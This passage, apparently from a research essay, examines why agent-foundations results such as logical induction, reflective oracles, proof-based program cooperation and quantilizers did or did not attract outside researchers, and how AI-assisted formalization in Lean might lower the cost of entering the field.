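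A logical inductor avoids this by valuing each trader's shares in many possible worlds. A world marks every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. In each world either a sentence or its negation is true, so one share in each is always worth $1 in total. The traders are also complicated, because each submits a function that converts the day's prices into an order, and the algorithm has to find prices that work for all these functions at once. Anyone who wants to modify the method has to understand how these parts fit together.

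FairBot is much easier to learn. The proof in Lin and colleagues' appendix applies Löb's theorem only once, because a program playing its own copy has just one action to prove.

Reflective oracles are difficult to construct, but researchers can use them without repeating the construction. Kusum defines one in a paragraph and cites the earlier proofs that such an oracle exists and can be limit-computable, so readers don't need to study fixed-point theorems before they can follow her argument.

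Quantilizers fit worst. They have the lowest entry cost of the four, but their theory has few successors.

### People who carried the results into universities

Kuhn thought people learn much of an exemplar's lesson directly from other people, so it should matter who brings a result into a research group. Reflective oracles again fit this idea best. Leike worked on them at the Australian National University, Hutter's university, and Leike and Hutter later wrote about them with Wyeth, who went on to mentor Kusum.

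Oesterheld and Conitzer did something similar for two of the other results. At Carnegie Mellon, they wrote with Demski about inductive agents and developed the theory of cooperation by simulation with Emery Cooper. They published this work at TARK and the main AAAI conference, where researchers with no interest in MIRI could find it.

This explanation does not fully account for the history of quantilizers. Everitt and colleagues, at the Australian National University and DeepMind, took up quantilizers in 2017, a year after Leike and his co-authors solved the grain of truth problem. They thanked Leike for proofreading and Taylor for comments on quantilization. Leike and Taylor therefore helped with both results, at about the same time and partly at the same university, but only reflective oracles led to a series of papers that build on one another.

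### Results that people can run or measure

Proof-based cooperation fits this explanation best, because anyone can calculate the outcome of a match between modal agents. In 2013, LessWrong ran a tournament for programs that read each other's source code, and Duclaux and colleagues took some of their test programs from it.

They could also measure what happens when programs learn only part of the truth about their opponents. They used a scale from 0, where a program learns nothing about its opponent's identity, to 1, where it learns exactly which program it faces. In one set of experiments, programs cooperated only if they assigned a probability of at least 0.8 to facing an opponent with which they would normally cooperate. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at 0.47 on the scale, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48.

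Whether a result can be run does not fully explain how far outsiders extended it. Reflective oracles are the clearest exception, because nobody can run one, yet they have produced the longest chain of dependent results. The researchers who adopted them worked on AIXI, which can't be run either, so they were used to working without experiments. Quantilizers are another exception. Carey tested them on human demonstrations, but the tests did not lead to much further theory.

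Four cases are too few to separate five explanations, especially when the explanations overlap. Leike's role, for example, mattered partly because he worked among people who already faced the problem. The most important factor seems to be an established field whose members can recognize the result and use it as a component in their own work. Both of the results with active outside research have such a field.

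### Why quantilizers have few direct successors

Quantilizers were easy to start working on, and they had precisely stated open questions and capable people to spread them. They are also the closest of the four results to methods that AI developers use. But several features of the theory discouraged people from extending it.

Taylor's optimality theorem answers the main theoretical question about quantilizers. A better guarantee requires further information, such as the judgment of Farquhar's overseer, and getting that information has little to do with quantilizer theory.

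The largest remaining question about quantilization, which Demski and Garrabrant raised in 2019, is where a trusted base distribution would come from. People don't agree on what an answer would look like, so it isn't a puzzle in Kuhn's sense. For a language model, it amounts to asking whether the model's ordinary behaviour is safe, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

The idea is also simple enough for people to reinvent or rewrite. Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch rediscovered it in 2017. Turner and Tadepalli wrote their own definition because Taylor's and Carey's required an arbitrary choice when actions tie at the boundary of the top fraction. Under theirs, two tied actions with base probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 share the remaining probability in a ratio of two to one. This is tidier, but other researchers can continue their work without it.

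Simplicity therefore probably helped the idea spread while giving people less reason to study the original theory or join a research community around it.

### Why logical induction has few outside users

One view is that logical induction solved its problem so completely that it left nothing for others to do. *Logical Induction* derives many properties from a single definition, some of which could have been follow-up papers. For example, if someone adds a new assumption to the theory and conditions the old prices on it, the resulting prices are a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. The proof turns any trader who could exploit the new prices into one who could exploit the old ones, using bets whose total losses stay small if the assumption is false.

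The theorem of Mercier and colleagues supports this view, since logical inductors already come as close to coherent probabilities for arithmetic as it allows.

The opposite view is that the remaining problems are too hard. One is how an agent should judge actions it never takes, the problem behind the choice between $5 and $10. Another is how to use limited computing power. Oesterheld and colleagues write that a theory of how best to spend, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem "cannot exist".

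Both views are partly right, because they concern different parts of the subject. The original paper answered most of its authors' questions about beliefs in the long run. It left open how to act on those beliefs and how to form good ones quickly, the questions that matter most to engineers.

But neither view explains the medium-sized problems that a few people found. Kosoy replaced logical sentences with observations, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh replaced proofs with games that settle bets. Oesterheld and colleagues left open a specific conjecture about building their agents from logical inductors. Their theory also works with any list of hypotheses, such as all three-layer neural networks or all programs up to eight megabytes, so someone could try a small version.

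A shortage of people who knew logical induction may explain its limited uptake by outsiders better than a shortage of problems to work on. "Logical Induction" had five authors, all with close ties to MIRI, which soon turned mainly to other research. No university group took up the method as Hutter's circle took up reflective oracles, and newcomers had to master an unusually complicated construction without much help. If this explanation is right, a single active group could have changed the outcome.

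### Who counts as an outsider

The definition of an outside author is easy to apply, but it groups together people who were independent in very different ways. Wyeth counts as an outsider, though he had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote with Taylor and Leike, and thanked Fallenstein for feedback. Everitt and colleagues also received advice from Taylor, but the only funding their acknowledgements mention is an Australian research grant.

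Cooperation by simulation is another mixed case. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* went through anonymous review at a major conference, but its funders included the Cooperative AI Foundation and Jaan Tallinn's donor-advised fund. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, paid for Oesterheld's doctoral fellowship. Cooper began the project while working for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

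A sceptic could argue that such authors are weak evidence of whether a result attracts people from rival approaches. Funders who worry about AI risk favour this kind of work, and researchers may choose topics they expect to win grants, so some of the papers might not exist without that money.

However, an interest in the subject can also lead to a grant. Few funders support research on reflective oracles, so someone who takes it up for other reasons will probably apply to the same few places. It helps to ask whether a person had the problem before the tie. Hutter and the Google team clearly did. Kusum is closer to the opposite, because she wrote her paper during an AI safety fellowship.

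Mentoring makes a paper weaker evidence that a result interests people outside the community, but the paper can still be good evidence that the result teaches well. Kuhn expected exemplars to work through this kind of teaching, in which a newcomer learns to solve a new problem by studying an old solution. Wyeth seems to have taught Kusum this way.

Among those who reused the proof technique, Duclaux and colleagues have the fewest visible links to MIRI. They are outside MIRI but share many of its concerns. Five of the six list an affiliation with EuroSafeAI in Zürich, and they present their work as a contribution to AI alignment.

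### Can AI help lower the entry cost?

Formalization can remove much of the difficulty that outside reviewers had with MIRI's proofs in 2016. If the Lean kernel accepts a proof, readers don't need to know the author or trust a reviewer, but they still have to check the definitions and decide whether the theorem matters.

Formalization takes much less work with AI. Few small teams could have written as much Lean code by hand as Duclaux and colleagues produced with AI agents. It also helped that they started from Foundation, a public library of formalized logic.

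They also used AI to find literature, check mathematical arguments and edit the text, but say they did not use it to propose hypotheses or set the direction of the research. Levine also wrote his survey with AI collaborators, and maintains a public repository where mathematicians can submit solutions and new problems. AI tools make it easier for a newcomer to learn the background and check an idea. People still had to decide which questions were worth asking and which definitions captured them.

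So far, the clearest examples all concern program games, the area with the best supply of small puzzles. Ondras used Lean, as Berns and Duclaux's team did. *Lean-Verified Handshake* uses it to build a commitment device for AI agents that can't read each other's code. Agents declare through a shared wrapper whether they will cooperate, and the declaration binds them. Ondras started from the theory of program equilibrium, but the device doesn't need to search for proofs as FairBot does.

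These projects don't show that AI help would bring outsiders to quantilizers, where proofs were never the obstacle. AI help could make more difference to logical induction, because AI agents might be able to handle the details of traders and possible worlds that make the method hard to modify, though a newcomer would still need a problem worth solving with it.

Easier proofs will also change how much we can learn about an exemplar from later work. If AI agents can prove the outcome of a match between two programs in days, a long list of solved matches will be weaker evidence that many people have learned the technique. New definitions and well-chosen problems will be better evidence, as long as people rather than AI systems supply them.
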